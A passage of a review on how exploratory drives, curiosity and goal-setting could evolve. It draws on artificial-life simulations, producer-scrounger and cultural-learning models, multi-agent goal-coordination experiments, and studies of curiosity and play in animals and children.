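In *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, Bailey (2025) tested whether a population could give up a habit that had become harmful. His agents, called Ents, live in a three-dimensional world, eat plants and reproduce in pairs. Their reward has seven parts, for food, offspring, pain and four kinds of exchangeable goods. One of these goods is a coin that has no use and takes time and energy to collect. Bailey set its reward at 0.3, the same as for food, so the Ents learned to collect coins.

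An Ent inherits from its mother a weight for each reward and a record of how much of that reward to expect by a given age. When it becomes a mother, it compares the reward it has received with what it expected, and adjusts the weights and expectations it passes on. Only the weight for pain is fixed. For example, if it expected 6 units of reward from coins by its present age but has received 4, it passes on a slightly lower weight for coins and a lower expectation. If it has received 8, it passes on higher ones.

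This rule strengthens whatever a mother has done more than expected, without using any information about whether coins are good or bad. Ents that spend their time on coins have fewer offspring, so most revisions come from mothers that collected fewer coins, and this corrects the rule.

Populations were safe when up to 30 coins appeared every ten seconds, and always died out at 50 or more. Bailey then started the supply at 10 coins and raised it steadily, so that it would reach either 107 or 150 after 10,000 seconds. An Ent lives for at most about 200 seconds. The table shows the percentage of populations that survived, out of 10 or 12 in each case.

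| What could change | Slower rise | Faster rise |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Bodily traits, through genes | 0 | 0 |
| Learned behaviour | 0 | 0 |
| Learned behaviour and bodily traits | 0 | 0 |
| Learned behaviour and rewards | 80 | 83 |
| All three | 75 | 0 |

With learning alone, the population survived longer but still died out, because the Ents kept learning to get coins. When mothers could revise the rewards, the weight for coins fell from 0.3 to about 0.03 or 0.04, and the Ents left most coins on the ground. When genetic change was added to the faster rise, the population died out. Bailey suggests that harmful combinations of bodily traits reduced the population before the rewards could adjust. In the slower rise, the Ents evolved into smaller animals with a maximum lifespan of about 118 seconds, and became so numerous that they could collect nearly all the coins and still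 survive.

Bailey also gave the coins real effects. When they worked as vitamins, adding energy and making reproduction more likely, their weight rose to the maximum of 1 and all 12 populations survived. When they worked as a weak poison and the supply rose slowly, the weight fell almost to zero and 75 per cent of populations survived. When the poison was stronger and the supply rose faster, every population died out. Because both conditions changed together, it's unclear which caused the extinctions.

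The Ents differ from animals in two ways. A mother's experience directly changes what her offspring inherit, which is closer to teaching than to genetic mutation. All Ents also share one neural network, trained on everyone's experience, so the rewards of a child with a higher weight for coins help to train the whole population rather than simply making that child keener on coins than its neighbours. Bailey describes the process as a majority vote.

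In a final experiment, Ents that had never encountered vitamins started with a weight of 0.001 for collecting them. The weight rose to 1 after about 15,000 seconds, while in a separate run the weight for useless coins stayed near zero. But Bailey had already included these objects in the reward function, so the populations changed only how much they valued them. He discusses a mechanism that would recognise new kinds of event and add rewards for them, but leaves open how to build one.

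### Survival without rewards

Agents can also evolve without a reward function. *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier, 2023) simulated thousands of agents on a grid of 200 by 400 cells. Most such simulations reset the world after each generation. This one ran for a million steps without a reset, so agents inherited the world as earlier generations had left it. Food grew faster near other food and towards the south, and overeating could strip an area almost bare.

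Offspring inherited a neural network with mutations. The network's weights stayed fixed for life, but it had a memory, so an agent could respond to its past. An agent reproduced if it kept its energy above a threshold for long enough, so it did not have to outscore other agents.

Three of the five populations collapsed after several generations. In the population the researchers analysed most closely, agents at first moved a lot because food was everywhere. When food grew scarce, after about 200,000 steps, some agents still travelled in straight lines and ate what they came across, but others now stayed near a patch of food and waited for it to spread.

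The researchers then tested 50 agents from this world, each alone in small rooms with different amounts of food. Nine ate more readily when food was scarce than when it was plentiful. They seemed to leave food uneaten where it would normally multiply, although it did not multiply in the test rooms. When the researchers allowed agents to reproduce in the room with plentiful food, they ate more as new agents appeared, then slowed down again.

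The travellers' apparent exploration could come from a drive to explore or from an inherited habit of walking straight ahead, and the tests don't distinguish between the two. Hamon and colleagues also leave for later work the question of how much memory helped the agents adapt.

In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) at Harvard's Kempner Institute ran a larger simulation with simpler agents. Populations exceeded 60,000, in worlds of up to 1,024 by 1,024 cells. Each agent inherited a small neural network with random changes. The agents had no memory and did not learn during their lives. To reproduce, an agent had to collect enough water, energy and biomass, the material that bodies are made of.

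In a world with a sea and a beach, agents that strayed onto land often failed to find their way back and died there. Their bodies left biomass on the beach, and the sea gradually ran out of it. One typical population without a sense of direction died out after about 185,000 steps. Another, whose agents had a built-in compass, also shrank at first. But at about step 150,000, some of its agents began walking inland to collect biomass and returning to the sea, and by step 200,000 they had cleared the beach.

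When agents had a compass, these expeditions evolved in every run in worlds of 256 by 256 cells or larger. Smaller populations were more likely to die out before the expeditions evolved. According to Aaron Walsman, who led the study, a large population is less likely to be wiped out early, so useful behaviour has more time to become established (John, 2026, *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?*).

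The success of these round trips for supplies depended on the shape of the coast, which suggests that the agents were doing something simpler than pursuing a goal. The trips evolved in all four runs on an island or an isthmus, where walking straight east or west always leads back to water, but in only two of four around a lake and three of four beside a channel. An agent could manage such trips by walking one way when it is short of biomass and the other way when it is short of water. It would not need to represent a destination, and these agents had no memory in which to store one.

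Agents with vision spent less time moving and more time eating than blind ones. They attacked less often, but about three quarters of their attacks killed another agent. Better senses reduced movement, so how much an agent moves is a poor measure of how well it explores.

### Could survival produce curiosity?

Horibe and Yoshida (2024) object, in *Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents*, that in most work on intrinsic motivation, designers decide in advance that something like novelty is good. They propose a "mortal agent" that would instead earn reward for keeping its internal state, such as its energy, within a healthy range. They expect that if it also had a memory and had to adapt to many situations, it would come to explore and to build an internal model of its surroundings, because both would help it stay alive.

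In Hamon and Bejjani's worlds, survival decides which agents reproduce but gives them nothing to learn from. Horibe and Yoshida's proposed agent would instead learn during its life from a reward linked to survival. A designer would still have to choose which internal quantities matter and what range is healthy, and so would be specifying the agent's bodily needs rather than its curiosity.

The paper reports no experiment and has no evolving population. Its hypothesis is plausible, given Rentschler and Roberts' finding that external reward can teach an agent with a memory to explore when tasks recur. But exploration learned this way might stop once the agent is safe and well fed. To show that curiosity had become a drive of its own, one would have to meet all the agent's needs and see whether it kept exploring.

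### What kind of thing evolved?

| Simulation | Offspring inherit | Changes during life | Reproduction depends on | What evolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ackley and Littman | Rating network, starting action network | Action network | Energy | Reward |
| Burtsev and colleagues | Network weights | Nothing | Energy and a willing neighbour | Behaviour |
| Kanagawa and Doya, food | Two reward weights | Behaviour | Energy | Reward, possibly an exploratory drive |
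| Kanagawa and Doya, predators | Four reward weights | Behaviour | Energy | Reward, possibly an exploratory drive |
| Bailey | Reward weights and expectations, sometimes bodily traits | Shared network | Size, energy and contact with a mate | Reward |
| Hamon and colleagues | Network with a memory | Contents of the memory | Energy kept above a threshold | Behaviour |
| Bejjani and colleagues | Network without a memory | Nothing | Water, energy and biomass | Behaviour |

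The best evidence for exploratory drives still comes from searches such as those by Singh and Zheng. These searches found that rewards for novelty were useful, but they involved no births or deaths. In the populations above, the closest equivalent is the reward for movement, which may have nothing to do with exploring.

Goal generation does not appear to have evolved in any published simulation, though some are described in similar terms. *A Tale of Two Animats* (2017) asks what it takes to have goals, and uses simulated creatures whose networks evolved for 60,000 generations. In a simple environment, 13 of 50 populations achieved a perfect score. But the researchers had fixed the task that determined fitness, so selection shaped how the creatures performed that task rather than an ability to generate goals.

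*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) offers a theory of how goal generation could develop from evolved preferences. Organisms first acquire many separate mechanisms that mark situations as good or bad. Those with more advanced brains can also imagine situations that don't yet exist and adopt a highly valued one as a goal, an ability the paper calls autotely. On this account, setting goals requires both evolved rewards, such as a liking for food, and the ability to represent future outcomes. The paper argues for this sequence but does not simulate it.

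### The missing experiment

To test whether selection favours goal-setting, researchers could start from Kanagawa and Doya's design, because each newborn already inherits its motives and learns its behaviour. Four strategies could compete in the same population, with the same bodies and the same size of network:

| Strategy | Offspring inherit | Learning depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Inborn behaviour | A complete policy | Nothing |
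| Food learner | A reward for food | Food |
| Novelty seeker | Rewards for food and novelty | Food and what is new |
| Goal-setter | A reward for food and a goal generator | Food and success at self-set goals |

The generator's genes would determine which features of the world can appear in a goal, how far a goal may differ from anything the agent has achieved, and how the agent chooses among possible goals. Colas and colleagues describe several rules for that choice, such as favouring goals of intermediate difficulty or outcomes the agent has rarely produced. Another gene would set how much of its time an agent spends on its own goals at each age. Running the generator should use energy, as extra brain tissue does.

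Food would lie behind obstacles that require pairs of skills, as in the example of the five skills. The researchers could vary how often the useful pairs change between generations, how long agents live, and how likely they are to die while practising. Three settings for each would give 27 worlds, and 20 runs in each world would give 540 runs. Kanagawa and Doya needed 10 to 12 hours for a run on one graphics processor, so 540 runs would take about 6,000 processor-hours. Agents that learn many goals would need more time.

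Each run should include a gene with no effect, to show how far a trait can drift by chance. The comparison with novelty seekers is just as important, because if they do as well as goal-setters in every world, selection would not favour goals over a simpler drive. Goal-setters should have their largest advantage where agents live long, practice is safe and later tasks are unpredictable. If goal-setters spread just as readily where the same two skills are always enough, the argument about unforeseen tasks is wrong.

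Afterwards, the researchers could test individuals in separate rooms, as Hamon and colleagues did. A well-fed agent that sets goals should keep practising when no food is available. Its actions should change when the researchers replace its current goal, and it should produce goals that none of its ancestors had. Disabling the goal generator in newborns should reduce how many offspring they have.

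A negative result would be hard to interpret if the population had to evolve goal-setting from scratch. An agent that generates goals gains little until it can also score its attempts and learn from them, so the early stages may be a net disadvantage. Some runs should therefore begin with a few complete goal-setters, perhaps one agent in a hundred. If they spread, selection favours goal-setting once it exists. Other runs should start with agents that have only a memory and a network that predicts outcomes, to test whether mutation can turn these into a goal generator.

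## How do other agents change the value of exploring?

In the proposed experiment, agents using any of the four strategies find food for themselves. An agent with a fifth strategy might do better than any of them by watching a goal-setter get past an obstacle and then eating some of the food behind it. The watcher would share the food without using the energy or taking the risks that the goal-setter's practice required. If many agents do this, a population may explore less than would be best for its members.

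### Producers and scroungers

Behavioural ecologists study this problem with the producer-scrounger game, which C. J. Barnard and R. M. Sibly applied to captive house sparrows in 1981. Producers search for food, and scroungers join producers that have found some. In the original model, as Dubois and Richard-Dionne describe it, a producer that finds food gets some of it before anyone else (the finder's advantage) and then shares the rest with all the scroungers.

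Suppose ten birds forage together and each producer finds one patch of 20 seeds a day. It eats 8 seeds before the scroungers arrive, then splits the other 12 equally with them. With P producers and S scroungers, each bird's daily food is

producer: 8 + 12/(1 + S)

scrounger: P × 12/(1 + S)

| Producers | Scroungers | Each producer eats | Each scrounger eats | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 20 | – | 200 |
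| 9 | 1 | 14 | 54 | 180 |
| 7 | 3 | 11 | 21 | 140 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 3 | 7 | 9.5 | 4.5 | 60 |

A lone scrounger eats almost four times as much as a producer, so scrounging spreads. Once scroungers outnumber producers, each producer eats more than each scrounger. With five of each, every bird eats 10 seeds. That is half of what each would eat if all ten searched, because scroungers don't look for food and half the patches go undiscovered.

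If finding a patch also uses energy worth 5 seeds, the balance shifts to three producers and seven scroungers, and each bird gains only 4.5 seeds a day. One more producer would add 20 seeds to the group's food and use energy worth 5, but the scroungers would eat more than half of those 20.

When searching costs nothing, the proportion of producers at the balance point is

(finder's advantage / size of the find) + (1 / size of the group)

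In the example, this is 8/20 + 1/10, or one half. If producers could eat 14 seeds before the others arrived, eight of the ten birds would search. In a very large group, the proportion of explorers approaches the share of a discovery that an explorer can keep for itself.

*A test of the producer-scrounger foraging game in captive flocks* notes that a group can reach this balance either through selection on inherited strategies or through individual experience. The spice finches in that study seem able to adjust how much they search as they learn what works best. A shortage of explorers in a group therefore does not prove that its members lack an inherited drive to explore.

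### Copying knowledge

Scroungers eat food that the producer would otherwise have had, but a bird that copies a way of opening nuts doesn't take the method away from its inventor. Even so, copying need not raise a population's average fitness, as the anthropologist Alan Rogers showed in 1988. *Model 18*, part of a tutorial on simulating cultural evolution, explains his result. Copying spreads if it takes less effort than individual learning, and the population settles into a mix of copiers and individual learners, with the same average fitness as a population where nobody copies.

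For example, suppose the right way of feeding is worth 10 units. An explorer loses 4 units discovering it, which leaves 6. A copier loses nothing and imitates a random member of the previous generation. Between generations, there is a 20 per cent chance that conditions change and all existing knowledge becomes useless.

If nearly everyone explores, a copier is right 80 per cent of the time and earns 8 units on average, so copying spreads. But copiers then increasingly imitate other copiers, whose knowledge may be out of date. If p is the proportion of explorers, a copier's average chance of being right, q, is

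q = 0.8 × [p + (1 − p)q]

Copiers earn the same 6 units as explorers when q = 0.6, which happens at p = 0.375. The population therefore settles at 37.5 per cent explorers and 62.5 per cent copiers. Everyone then earns 6 units, the same as if everyone explored.

If conditions changed in at least 40 per cent of generations, copying would not spread, because even a lone copier would be right at most 60 per cent of the time. Change between generations can therefore favour exploration by making both inborn behaviour and other animals' knowledge unreliable.

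### How explorers can keep an advantage

The copiers in Rogers's model imitate others whether or not it works. *Rogers' paradox recast and resolved* also considers a "critical social learner", which copies first and explores only if copying fails. If everyone in the example did this, and could tell when copying had failed, four in five would copy successfully and the rest would use 4 units exploring. The average would rise from 6 units to 9.2. *Resolving Rogers' Paradox with Specialized Hybrid Learners* likewise finds that copying raises a population's fitness when learners combine it with individual learning and can specialise. Selection would then preserve the ability to explore, although animals would use it less often.

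Evolution doesn't always favour selective copying. *Rogers' paradox recast and resolved* found that pure copying can spread in a spatially structured population even if it lowers average fitness below that of individual learners.

Explorers can also benefit from practice in ways that others can't share. A young bird that sees an adult crack a nut may learn that nuts contain food, but it still has to learn to crack them. If an inventor needed 50 attempts to discover the idea and 500 more to master it, a watcher can skip the first 50 but still needs the other 500. Copying should therefore reduce the benefit of seeking novelty more than the benefit of practising self-set goals, because seeking novelty often leads to discoveries that others can easily use. This is a conjecture, since neither Rogers's model nor the producer-scrounger game includes practice.

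An explorer's losses matter less if the copiers are its relatives. According to Hamilton's rule, selection can favour an act that costs an individual c and benefits its relatives by b if

r × b > c

where r measures how closely they are related and is 0.5 for full siblings. Suppose exploring leaves an animal 2 units worse off, but six siblings copy the discovery and gain 2 units each. Then r × b is 0.5 × 12 = 6, which is more than the cost. Hamon (2025), in *Towards open-ended dynamics in Artificial Life and Artificial Intelligence*, his doctoral thesis, summarises a related simulation in which parents evolved to give food to their young where the young could hardly survive alone. This required parents to recognise their kin and families to stay near one another. The parents shared food and not discoveries, but an explorer would probably need similar conditions for its relatives to be the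 main beneficiaries.

### Goals that take two

Some goals also require other agents. Suppose two robots can carry a table together but neither can lift it alone. If each independently picks from ten equally likely goals, both will pick the table in about 10 of 1,000 trials, compared with 100 if they always shared a goal. Each robot will also try to lift the table about 90 times while the other is pursuing a different goal. Even a perfectly skilled robot would therefore fail in about nine attempts out of ten, and it couldn't tell whether it or its partner was at fault.

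In *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments*, Nisioti, Masquil and colleagues (2022) tested how much this matters. Two simulated agents move around a room with six landmarks on its walls. Six goals each require an agent at one particular landmark, so a single agent can achieve them. Fifteen cooperative goals each require agents at two different landmarks and earn twice as much reward.

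During training, each agent scored itself on its own goal and did not know the other's. If both agents pick at random from these 21 goals, they choose the same cooperative goal in only about 3 per cent of episodes. When one picks a cooperative goal, the other's goal includes neither of the two landmarks about 48 per cent of the time, and in those cases the attempt is almost certain to fail.

The researchers compared four ways of choosing goals during training, with 20 runs of each. In the tests afterwards, they always gave both agents the same goal.

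| How the agents got their goals in training | Average reward in tests |
|---|---|
| Each agent picked its own | 0.828 |
| Researchers assigned a shared goal in half of the episodes | 0.913 |
| Researchers assigned a shared goal in every episode | 0.917 |
| One agent sent the other a message before each episode | 0.914 |

Agents that shared a goal half the time did almost as well as agents that always shared one. The averages understate the effect on cooperation because they include individual goals, which the agents learned about equally well under every method. With only cooperative goals, the gap between agents that shared goals and independent agents was larger. The gap was narrower in a smaller room with three landmarks and six goals, where independent agents eventually caught up.

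Agents with shared goals also learned to divide the work. When given a cooperative goal involving two landmarks, an agent trained with fully shared goals went to its preferred one in 92 per cent of episodes, compared with 72 per cent for independent agents. With a fixed division of labour, neither agent has to work out where the other is going.

### How messages came to align goals

In the fourth method, the goal-coordination game, the program randomly makes one agent the leader before each episode. The leader picks a goal and sends one of 30 messages, and the follower receives the message and then picks its own goal. Each agent keeps a table with a row for every goal and a column for every message. Each entry estimates the reward the agent can expect from combining that goal with that message. The leader favours the message with the highest entry in its goal's row, and the follower favours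 the goal with the highest entry in the message's column.

The messages mean nothing at first. Suppose the leader wants agents at the red and blue landmarks and sends message 7, and the follower happens to pick the same goal. If they succeed, each agent raises its table entry for that goal and message 7, which makes both more likely to repeat the pairing. Neither agent sees the other's goal or reward, and neither is rewarded for agreeing. By the middle of training, the two tables were nearly identical.

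This process was slower at the start than assigning shared goals, because a message can gain meaning only if the agents are skilled enough to earn some reward. It also needed more messages than goals. With 21 messages for 21 goals, an early misunderstanding could use up a message needed for another goal, and some goals then stayed mismatched.

The agents did not always choose the same goal. When Nisioti and colleagues made cooperative goals worth four times as much as individual ones, some followers learned to exploit the leader's plans. If the leader announced that it was going to the red landmark, the follower chose the goal "red and blue" and went to blue. The follower earned the full cooperative reward, while the leader earned a quarter as much. Unlike a scrounger, the follower took nothing from the leader and did part of the work.

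### Why independent choice failed

Independent agents might do badly because they misinterpret their failures or because they get too little useful practice. To separate these explanations, the researchers told each agent both goals. The agents learned to recognise incompatible pairs of goals but performed no better, which suggests the shortage of practice was the main problem. The test isn't conclusive, because a policy that takes two goals as input is also harder to learn. When the researchers gave both goals only to the part of the program that estimates future reward, the agents did slightly better than independent ones, but not as well as those that exchanged messages.

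Choosing goals by learning progress didn't help either. An agent's success at a cooperative goal depends on what its partner is doing, so the estimates of progress were very noisy and the agents chose goals more or less at random. A cooperative goal can therefore look like a distractor even though the agents could learn to achieve it together.

In all these experiments, the researchers built in the goal-setting mechanism. They listed the 21 goals, wrote a success test for each and programmed the agents to pick among them. Only the alignment of goals emerged, through learning during the agents' lives and without selection between agents. The results show that agents that already set goals can learn to coordinate them, but they are not evidence that goal-setting itself can emerge.

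### Collective exploration from varied tasks

Another experiment in Hamon's thesis left out the goal generator. In *Emergence of Collective Open-Ended Exploration from Decentralized Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Bornemann, Nisioti and colleagues (2023) trained two agents with separate neural networks on chains of three tasks. In one chain, the agents had to activate two landmarks to make a yellow object appear, take it to a machine that turned it into a cyan one, and bring the cyan object together with a pink one. Each episode had a new chain, and the agents had 1,000 steps to work out what to do without instructions.

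When either agent completed a task, both received the reward, so an agent that had contributed nothing still learned to repeat whatever it had been doing, a problem similar to free-riding. Pairs that always trained together developed unequal skills and failed the third task in most episodes. When the agents spent about half of their training episodes alone, both became more skilled, and together they solved over 70 per cent of the chains.

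The trained agents often split up to search and tried one combination of objects after another. They did equally well with objects of new shapes and colours, though this was an easy test because appearance had never indicated what an object did. A harder test required one agent to keep activating a pressure plate while the other took an object to a machine. Every task in training had been possible for one agent alone, but the agents still solved this one in 45 per cent of trials. Often both agents kept returning to the plate until one broke away to explore.

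The agents could also solve chains of six tasks when they had 4,000 steps, and they did better on the later tasks if they received no rewards during the test. Bornemann and colleagues suggest that an intrinsic motivation to explore emerged. A simpler explanation is that unfamiliar reward values hurt performance, since each network takes the latest reward as an input and completing a fourth task would have produced a value it had never encountered.

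Hamon is more cautious in the thesis. The agents periodically switched between kinds of interaction, which he says could be an early form of goal selection, but confirming this needs further work. He also observed no truly curious behaviour, since the agents explored only where they might directly earn a reward.

He therefore tried a world in which a single agent combines coloured objects according to hidden recipes, only one of which brings a reward. After completing that recipe, the agent collects reward until the end of the trial whatever it does. Partway through each episode, a different recipe becomes the rewarding one. After training with a limited set of colours, the agent used its spare time to test other combinations, then exploited what it had learned as soon as the rewarding recipe changed. An agent trained with unlimited colours did not do this. These results are preliminary,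 and Hamon illustrates them with single episodes. The experiment comes close to the test proposed for Horibe and Yoshida's mortal agent, because the agent kept exploring when it had nothing more to gain in that trial. But it was preparing for a change that had occurred in every training episode, so its curiosity still depended on later reward.

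## What do animals and children show about how these drives evolved?

Like Hamon's simulated agent, real animals explore with no obvious gain, and many play. Exploring, playing and setting goals often occur together, but evidence that a species does one is not evidence that it does the others.

An animal explores for information when it acts to find something out, as a kitten does when it sniffs a new box. Play is harder to define. The review *Play in Elephants* uses five criteria: the behaviour has no apparent function, is voluntary and pleasurable, is exaggerated, is repeated, and occurs when the animal isn't under stress. A kitten that pounces on a leaf is playing. An animal invents a goal when it picks an outcome that isn't set by its needs or by anyone else, and adjusts its behaviour to achieve it. A child who decides to cross the dining room without touching the floor is playing and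 has also invented a goal.

### Exploring for information

Exploration is widespread among animals. Pelz and Kidd (2020), in *The elaboration of exploratory play*, cite studies of mammals, birds, crabs, bees, ants, moths and a roundworm. In many primate experiments, however, lemurs, monkeys and all the great apes look for clues to where food is hidden, so they may only want the food. Mice are a better example of exploration for its own sake. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* cites experiments in which mice preferred highly variable stimuli, even after they knew what to expect. This suggests a liking for variety rather than a drive to learn.

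In *Chimpanzees and children are curious about social interactions*, Lewis, Ritov and colleagues (2025) tested whether chimpanzees and children value information when no food depends on it. They gave 27 adult chimpanzees at a Ugandan sanctuary a minute with two boxes, each containing a tablet. One tablet showed two chimpanzees interacting, and the other showed a chimpanzee alone. The chimpanzees watched the interaction for an average of 7.0 seconds and the lone chimpanzee for 4.2. Thirty children aged four to six had half a minute with similar videos of children, and watched the interaction for 14.0 seconds and the lone child for 9.7. A scene with two individuals contains more information than a scene with one, so the preference may not be specifically social.

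In a second experiment, one box dispensed jackfruit seeds and another had a tablet. Sixteen chimpanzees stayed away from the seeds for 40.3 seconds out of 60 when the tablet showed a fight, and for 35.1 when it was blank. But only the males spent longer at the tablet when it showed a fight (7.6 seconds instead of 1.7), so time away from the seeds is a poor measure of what the females would give up for information. The males may also have responded to sound and movement, which the blank tablet lacked. For children, marbles replaced the seeds, and a video of one child replaced the blank tablet. Four-year-olds stayed away from the marbles longer when the video was social, while five- and six-year-olds stayed away longer when it showed one child.

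Experiments with infants show more clearly that exploration can depend on what the explorer doesn't understand. *Not Playing by the Rules* (Chu and Schulz, 2023) describes 11-month-olds who tended to bang an object that had seemed to pass through a wall and to drop one that had seemed to defy gravity. When the experimenters revealed a hole in the wall, infants stopped exploring this way.

### What the fruit-fly study measured

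The flies in *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* had very little to find out. In the original experiment, researchers fixed the heads of nine flies and recorded their brain activity while they walked on a floating ball in the dark. The 2026 paper compared these recordings with the simulated flies in three ways:

- **Turning.** The individual differences that DIAYN reproduced were in how often flies turned right or left. Nine of the 20 algorithms produced simulated flies that never turned or turned only one way.
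- **Predicting turns.** Activity in one brain region 8 to 15 seconds before a turn predicted its direction with 66.5 per cent accuracy, where chance is 50. The fly's movements over the same period gave 60.5 per cent. For DIAYN the figures were 82.1 and 74.7, so its turns were too predictable, but the ratio between the two figures was the same.
- **Patterns of activity.** In the flies, the difference in activity between the two sides of this region varied with turning speed, and the sum varied with forward speed. DIAYN's network contained a similar pattern.

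These are measures of resemblance in flies that had no outcomes to choose between. The researchers suggest that selection favours flies with different habits because together they explore more of the world, but the study has no data on survival or offspring.

### Do people follow learning progress?

Several experiments have tested whether people choose activities as the robots of Baranes and Oudeyer did. In a touchscreen game, 102 Dutch four-year-olds guessed where characters were hiding. Each character's hiding places were predictable, but not perfectly, and children could switch to another character at any time. Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024) found in *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* that the children preferred characters that were newer to them and offered more progress. Children who cared more about progress also learned better, but this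 is only a correlation, and good learners may have more progress to notice.

Other studies partly agree. *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues) found that people were more likely to stay in an environment while they were learning quickly there. *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) let people choose freely among learning activities and also reports evidence that they track their progress. But in *The effects of task difficulty, novelty and the size of the search space*, people who moved gradually from easy games to harder ones also tried the hardest games, even when these were far beyond their skill. Learning progress alone would give them little reason to do this, though they may have wanted to know what games there were.

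Researchers also disagree about how to calculate learning progress. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue that a version used by Poli's group can be inefficient because it doesn't take the absolute value of the change. Under that version, someone who gets worse at a game has a reason to stop playing, whereas Baranes and Oudeyer's robots would go back and practise. Chartouny and colleagues call for new experiments to distinguish between the interpretations.

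In all these studies, the researchers supplied the activities, so the results are evidence about how people choose among goals or tasks, not how they generate them.

### Needless costs

Chu and Schulz studied goal generation more directly by asking whether children make easy tasks harder when they play. In one experiment, 38 four- and five-year-olds each did two tasks. In one, they fetched a pencil, either from a cup within easy reach or from high on a wall. In the other, they fetched stickers from the middle of a room, either by walking straight there or by following a longer spiral path on the carpet. The experimenter asked for help with one task and presented the other as a game with the same target.

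Two more experiments involved searching. In one, a ball was equally likely to be in a single drawer or in one of a set of twelve. In the other, a button that played music could be on a toy with two buttons or on a toy with eight. Searching the smaller set first is more efficient. The table shows how many children chose the larger set.

| Task | With a practical purpose | In play |
|---|---|---|
| Pencils, ages 4–5 | 7 of 19 (37%) | 13 of 19 (68%) |
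| Stickers, ages 4–5 | 0 of 19 | 12 of 19 (63%) |
| Searching, ages 4–5 | 9 of 40 (23%) | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Searching, repeat study, ages 4–5 | 10 of 40 (25%) | 30 of 40 (75%) |
| Searching, age 3 | 17 of 29 (59%) | 22 of 29 (76%) |

The odds ratio for pencils and stickers combined was 7.0, but the size of the effect is very uncertain because the 95 per cent confidence interval was 2.1 to 36.7. The differences for the pencils alone and for the three-year-olds were not statistically significant. Most of the older children knew which search was easier, including most of those who chose the harder one in play.

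The children did not behave at random. All 13 who wanted a pencil from the wall reached straight for it, and 11 of the 12 who avoided the direct route to the stickers kept to the spiral. Some made the task harder. Six went round the spiral twice, one walked it backwards, and another went round five times, at one point putting the stickers back in the box before setting off again.

In terms of the pair (z, R), the experimenters chose the outcome z, such as having the stickers, and the children changed R, the rule for what counted as a proper way to get them. Changing the rule is part of inventing a goal. The experimenters also provided the spiral and used the word "play", so the children may have been acting on their idea of what a game is. The adults in Davidson and colleagues' study invented whole games, but only because the researchers asked them to. Judging from everyday life, children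 almost certainly invent goals unprompted, but these experiments don't show how often or why.

Other animals also make things hard for themselves, as when crows and primates balance on unstable branches. Chu and Schulz note that the handicaps other species adopt are closely tied to how they normally move, while those humans adopt vary far more. A crow on an unstable branch might have the goal of staying up, or might just enjoy wobbling. One test would be to change the branch so that the crow's usual movements no longer worked, and see whether it found another way to stay on.

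### What play costs and what it brings

*The Association Between Play Fighting and Information Gathering during Subsequent Contests* gives the usual argument that play is useful: it takes time and resources and raises the risk of predation, so it could persist only if its benefits outweighed these drawbacks. One proposed benefit is motor training, in which play develops muscles and the nervous system. Another is training for the unexpected, in which animals seek out awkward situations and learn to cope with them.

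*Risky Business*, a study of wild Javan slow lorises, found some support for both. These venomous primates played in the postures that adults use to inject venom in fights. They also played more on moonlit nights and on rainy nights, when branches are slippery. The researchers count both conditions as risky, but moonlight might also help a loris see its playmates. The researchers could not establish that play prepares lorises for real fights.

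*The practicality of practice*, a mathematical model, shows how the benefits of practice could outweigh its drawbacks. In the model, an inexperienced animal is in great danger from predators while it feeds, and the danger falls steadily as it gets better at avoiding them. It can learn this skill by feeding or by playing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a beginner has a 2 per cent risk of death each time it feeds, an expert has a 0.1 per cent risk, and it takes ten sessions to become an expert. About 11 per cent of animals that learn by feeding would die before they finish. The model assumes that playing is as safe as feeding is for an expert, so only 1 per cent of those that learn by playing would die, though they would miss ten meals. If each session of play carried a beginner's risk, 18 per cent would die, so the argument depends on how dangerous play is in the wild.

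Evidence of later benefits is mostly indirect. Lewis and colleagues cite a study in which more curious orangutans were more likely to succeed at problem-solving tasks. As with the Dutch four-year-olds, cause and effect are unclear, because a capable animal may be both more curious and better at solving problems. Neither result shows that curious individuals survive longer or have more young.

### Childhood, protection and habitat

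A long, protected childhood should favour practising skills before they are needed. According to a popular theory, humans explore widely as children, while adults keep them safe, and later use what they learned. If so, children might explore less widely as they get older.

Pelz and Kidd found the opposite in 105 American children aged 22 months to 12 years. Each child played a tablet game about cooking for monsters, without instructions, and the researchers analysed the first five minutes. They measured how repetitive the play was by compressing the list of each child's actions as a computer file. A repeated sequence such as chop, boil, chop, boil compresses to a smaller size than a varied one. Older children played in more complex ways and discovered more objects per touch, although age explained only 4.5 per cent of the variation in discoveries.

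The study compared children of different ages instead of following the same children over time. It included no adults, so exploration may still narrow later. Older children also touched parts of the screen that did nothing less often, so some of the difference may come from skill rather than curiosity.

Comparisons between species also cast doubt on a simple link between long childhoods and curiosity. Pelz and Kidd point out that wild orangutans show little curiosity despite their relatively long lives and childhoods. Protection from danger isn't enough either, since most primates explore far less than humans even when they are safe. Company also seems to matter, as Lewis and colleagues report that great apes are more curious about objects when others are present and that orangutans from more social populations explore more. These comparisons cover only a few related species that differ in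 many other ways, so they can't isolate the effect of childhood, protection or habitat.

### How curiosity could guide evolution

Selection can only act on traits that already occur. Oudeyer and Smith (2016), in *How Evolution May Work Through Curiosity-Driven Developmental Process*, propose that curiosity affects which traits occur, because it leads young animals to develop skills that selection never favoured directly.

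The main example is a four-legged robot on a baby's play mat. It could turn its head, bite, move a leg and make sounds, and it favoured actions whose effects it was getting better at predicting. It could reach a toy elephant to bite and a hanging toy to hit, and a second robot imitated any sound directed at it. The first robot began with disorganised movements, then tried one kind of movement at a time. Next it tried actions on the wrong objects, such as making sounds at the elephant. It usually went on to bite the elephant, then hit the hanging toy, and finally exchange sounds with the other robot. The engineers had not specified this order, and it sometimes varied, but it was regular enough to look like an inborn programme.

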